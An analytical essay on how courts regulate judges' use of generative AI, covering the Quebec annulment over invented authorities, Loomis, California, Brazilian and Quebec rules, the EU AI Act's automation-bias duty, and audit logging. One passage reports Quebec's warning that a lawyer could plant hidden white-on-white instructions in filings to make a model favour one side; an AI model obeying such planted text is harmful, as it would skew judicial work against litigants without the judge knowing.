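The Quebec ruling on the arbitrator who cited nonexistent authorities is the closest AI counterpart so far to *Crinion*. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sums up the principle as allowing assistance but not delegation. Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the award because the invented decisions were central to its reasoning and the arbitrator had in effect handed his decision to the tool. He did not hold that using a drafting tool, or even citing a false reference, automatically invalidates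 an award. He also applied the principle to law clerks, whose help must leave the decision-maker responsible for the drafting.

Sookman connects the ruling to an old maxim that whoever decides a case must hear it. The principle may be stricter for arbitrators than for judges, since the parties choose an arbitrator personally. It is also easier to apply to errors of commission than to errors of omission, which may leave no trace in the award.

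### Rules that require a step

Some rules on judicial AI require a specific step, so an outsider can check whether anyone took it. Others state only that the judge remains responsible, which matters after a mistake but does little to help her avoid one.

*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 decision of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, concerns risk scores rather than drafts. Eric Loomis objected that a judge had sentenced him with the help of COMPAS, whose maker would not reveal how it weighed the facts. The court allowed judges to keep using the scores but ordered written warnings in the reports that contain them:

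- The company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody can see how it calculates the score.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had validated it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies suggest that it may rate minority offenders as high risk too often.
- Its users must keep monitoring and adjusting it as the population changes.
- Its makers designed it for decisions by prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing.

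These warnings are accurate but hard to use, because a judge who reads that a score may be too high for a black defendant does not learn how much to discount it. The court's other requirement is more practical. A judge who considers a COMPAS score must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Her reasons must therefore stand without the score, but she is not required to think of them before she sees it.

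A rule that California's Judicial Council adopted in 2025 requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy on it. Staff must take reasonable steps to verify what the tools produce and correct mistakes. The policy must also require disclosure, but only when a work released to the public consists entirely of AI output. A court that makes judges edit every draft, as Los Angeles officials say theirs does, should never have to make that disclosure. This binding rule applies to judges only in work other than judging. Under a separate standard for rulings, judges should verify AI output and consider whether to disclose it.

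Under Resolution 615/2025 of Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, a judge may choose whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped to write it. Either way, the court's internal system must record the use automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The record doesn't depend on the judge's memory or candour, but it won't make her read the AI's text more carefully, and it misses anything she does with a chatbot on her own phone.

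In the judgment that told judges to verify JudgeGPT's references, the Supreme Court of Pakistan treated AI as an aid that must not replace a judge's reasoning. It left judicial policymakers to write detailed guidelines. UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) advise court organisations to assess tools before adopting them and to make audits possible, and advise individual judges to understand a tool's limits and check its output. This division of labour is sensible, but the guidelines are not binding on courts.

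| Rule | Specific step | Who takes it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Attach warnings; give independent reasons for the sentence | Authors of the report; judge | Binding in Wisconsin |
| California | Adopt a policy; verify output; label works written wholly by AI | Court and staff | Binding, but only advice for judges when judging |
| Brazil | Record automatically that AI helped with a ruling | Court's computer system | Binding |
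| Pakistan | Verify references, by no set method | Judge | Supreme Court judgment |
| UNESCO | Assess and audit tools; check output | Court; judge | Advice |
| Quebec | Check output against the original source; analyse the case first | Judge | Advice, and the second step is part of an optional checklist |

### Quebec's guidelines and its pilot

Quebec has the most detailed of these rules for the judge's own work. On 31 August 2026, the chief judges of its courts signed the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which apply to every level of court in the province. Under the guidelines, judges should not use generative AI for legal reasoning, assessing evidence, deciding who wins, or drafting any part of their reasons. The chief judges describe the guidelines as recommendations, though press summaries can make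 them sound like a ban.

Judges may consider using AI for secondary tasks, such as building a timeline from facts they have already identified or finding information in a particular document. They must check the result against their notes, the recording or the original source. They remain responsible for every fact and citation, including any errors the tool makes.

The guidelines also allow purely descriptive summaries, on the theory that reporting what a witness said differs from selecting what is relevant. This distinction is shaky because any summary has to leave something out, and choosing what to omit requires a judgment about relevance. Comparing the summary with the whole transcript would reveal the omissions, but it would also use up much of the time the summary saved. The chief judges accept that checking can cancel out the efficiency gains.

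They also warn judges about hidden instructions in documents that the parties supply. A lawyer could, for example, use white text on a white background to tell the model to stress one side's evidence without the judge seeing the instruction.

A checklist for judges includes something very close to decide-first ordering. Before using a tool, the judge asks herself whether she has formed her own analysis, avoided using generated text as the starting point for her reasons, and kept a record of her earlier thinking. If not, she should not use the tool. But the checklist is voluntary, and nobody else sees her answers.

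The Superior Court of Québec had already built stronger friction into software. Under its *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025), the chatbots in a pilot project were set to decline to draft judgments, interpret texts, summarise long documents or give legal opinions. They could translate, help with terminology and find references in legislation and internal documents. Twenty-two volunteers, about 11% of the court's judges, took part between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the court's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026).

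A tool that doesn't draft can't cause automation bias towards its drafts, but judges lose the benefits of drafting. It also can't stop them from using other AI tools. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) acknowledges that by 2024 several judges were personally using AI tools without oversight, which was one reason for starting the pilot.

Rules for judges can also fail to cover their staff. Canadian Lawyer's survey *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* found that judges at eleven courts follow the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, but only three courts have rules for law clerks. An intern and a clerk had used the AI in the two American rulings withdrawn in July 2025.

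### The EU's duty of awareness

Unlike these rules, the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Its strictest ordinary duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, but not tools for purely administrative work. Under Article 14, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable them to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on its output.

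These duties do not apply to courts' systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the high-risk duties will start on 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes the administration of justice, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

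Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) wrote *Automation Bias in the AI Act* before this delay, but their doubts about the duty still apply. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They fear that providers will think they can comply just by posting a notice, such as a line on the screen telling judges not to trust the output too much. They think the article should instead require measures that make the bias less likely, because it demands *effective* oversight.

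Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the law gives the duty to only one of the parties that can address the bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the court controls the judge's workload, training and working conditions, which can all affect how carefully she checks. Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, but they find it plausible to read the two articles together, so that a court would also have to address the causes it controls.

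Proving a breach would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and one bad ruling rarely shows that the judge was biased. Restaging the decision as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the conditions of the review, including time stamps that might show inattention.

Their most fundamental objection is that nobody can identify an unbiased "true" ruling to compare with the judge's. They argue that the only way to test the result of a legal procedure is another legal procedure, such as an appeal. This seems right for contested questions of law or fairness, but they overstate the difficulty of identifying simpler errors, such as citing a precedent that doesn't exist or attributing to a witness something they didn't say. A regulator could plant such errors to compare two versions of an interface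 without knowing the correct outcome of any case.

Article 14 could also lead providers to design tools that people trust too little, because providers face a fine if judges defer too much but not if judges ignore good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this drawback to protect human autonomy. They propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to the latest research on how people use AI, which would at least let the required measures change with the evidence.

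The duty may also be avoidable. Some systems on the list are not classed as high-risk if they pose no significant risk of harm, and the provider makes that assessment itself. One exemption covers certain tools that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment. A vendor might argue that a tool that writes reasons after the judge has decided only supports her work, though Liu's finding about delegated reasons counts against this.

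EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, may cover some cases that the AI Act misses. In *SCHUFA*, a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision depended decisively on the automated result, even if a person had the formal power to depart from it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could still be found to be automated even if the AI Act's oversight duties were met. It is still unclear how this would apply to a judge who signs a machine's draft.

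### Judge, court and vendor

The sensible way to divide responsibility is by what each party can control. A judge can read the file, test a draft and refuse to sign it. Her court chooses the tool, decides how many cases she gets and writes the rules for her clerks. The vendor designs the interface and knows, or could find out, how often the tool makes mistakes.

The law provides much better ways to challenge a judge's ruling than to challenge the software contract or the size of the caseload. An appeal can correct the result for one litigant, but the appeal court usually has no power over the other two. American judges are generally immune from claims for damages over their rulings, so a person who loses money or liberty because of an invented precedent can't expect compensation from the judge who relied on it.

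Discipline is poorly suited to missed errors, because careful judges make them too. US federal law lets chief judges dismiss misconduct complaints that only dispute the merits of a ruling. This protects independence, since a judge who feared punishment for every mistake might rule to please whoever could punish her. It is easier to justify disciplining a judge who certifies that she opened ten cases when she opened none, because her offence is the false record rather than the legal error. A required review therefore gives disciplinary bodies a clearer rule to enforce than a general duty to remain responsible.

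Courts outside the EU can impose duties on vendors by contract. They could require vendors to report error rates from tests with planted mistakes, give advance notice of changes to the underlying model, and provide access to the records an auditor would need. A court that buys a tool without these terms can still tell its judges to be careful, but it will know little more than they do about what could go wrong.

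### Blame without the time to check

Critics of human oversight object that a formal review can exist mainly so that the reviewer takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person in charge of an automated system may absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and its makers. A judge who must approve more drafts than she can read would be in this position.

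Some invented figures show when the objection succeeds. Suppose a court gives a judge 100 drafts a month, a proper check takes 40 minutes, and she has 20 hours for the work. Then:

Share she can check properly = hours available ÷ (drafts × hours per check) = 20 ÷ (100 × 2/3) = 30%

Suppose a court's rules require a judge to verify every draft, and she has 20 hours to review 100 drafts that each take about 40 minutes to check properly. Verifying them all would take about 67 hours. She can check 30 properly and skim the other 70, or spend 12 minutes on each. Either way, she will have broken the rule when an error turns up, and the court can point to her signature on the ruling.

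The court could send her fewer drafts, reserve the tool for simple matters, or pay staff to do the other 47 hours of checking, roughly a week's work for one lawyer. It could also keep the 20 hours and openly accept that she will check only a sample. That may be reasonable for routine orders, but then the court has chosen the risk and should answer for it.

Logs and audits support this reply only if they cover the institution as well as the judge. Time stamps like those from Utah's warrant system can show that a judge spent 46 seconds on a document. That looks damning on its own, but rather different beside a record of how many others were waiting. A fair audit would therefore examine workload, training and the tool's known error rate along with the judge's clicks. The framework for Quebec's pilot went some way towards this by making training mandatory, calling for error monitoring and a public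 report, and making the Chief Justice responsible for the arrangements.

The objection is weaker when the judge had a real choice. A judge who uses a public chatbot against her court's advice to save time is not taking the blame for anyone else, and neither is one who uses her court's drafting tool when she could decline it without penalty. But a court that has cut staff because it expects the tool to make up for the loss has taken away much of that choice.

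### Logs and the secrecy of deliberation

A more detailed log is more useful to an appeal court but exposes more of how a judge thinks. Legal systems protect that thinking with good reason, since a judge who expects strangers to read her first thoughts may avoid trying out an argument she might later reject. The US Supreme Court said in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) that examining a judge about her mental processes would destroy judicial responsibility. Quebec's guidelines apply the secrecy of deliberations to all use of generative AI and advise judges not to give draft judgments or notes on current cases to any tool.

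Logs could also threaten judges' independence, because they let a judge's superiors compare her with her colleagues. A court president who sees that one judge rejects twice as many drafts as the others might ask her why she is so slow. She might then start accepting more drafts, in which case a log meant to reveal automation bias would have increased it. Concern about profiling judges in general led France in 2019 to outlaw using judges' names in published rulings to analyse or predict their behaviour.

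It also matters who holds the records. In the Quebec pilot, the vendor and the province's justice ministry provided the secure environment. The court describes strong safeguards, including encryption, and nothing suggests that officials read anything. But governments are parties to many cases, and a vendor may want to use the records to improve its product. The privacy of a judge's deliberations should not depend on either one's restraint.

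These concerns are much stronger for some records than for others. A record that a particular version of a tool produced a draft on a certain date reveals almost nothing about the judge's reasoning. Brazil's automatic record appears to be roughly of this kind. A log of when she opened the draft and its sources reveals a little more, and would show whether a required review was a formality. Her prompts and the successive drafts are the most sensitive records, but also the best evidence of whether she delegated the decision.

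A court could treat the three differently. It could tell the parties that a tool had helped with the ruling, so that they know to check it. The judiciary's own auditors could study the times across many judges, with names removed. The prompts and drafts could stay sealed unless the losing side found a specific problem, such as a nonexistent precedent central to the ruling. An appeal judge would then read them privately and decide whether the parties should see any of them.

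The court would still need random audits to find omissions, and to find errors in the cases of people who can't afford to look for them. Judges could also bypass the system by using AI on their own phones, and they would have more reason to do so as the official log became more intrusive.
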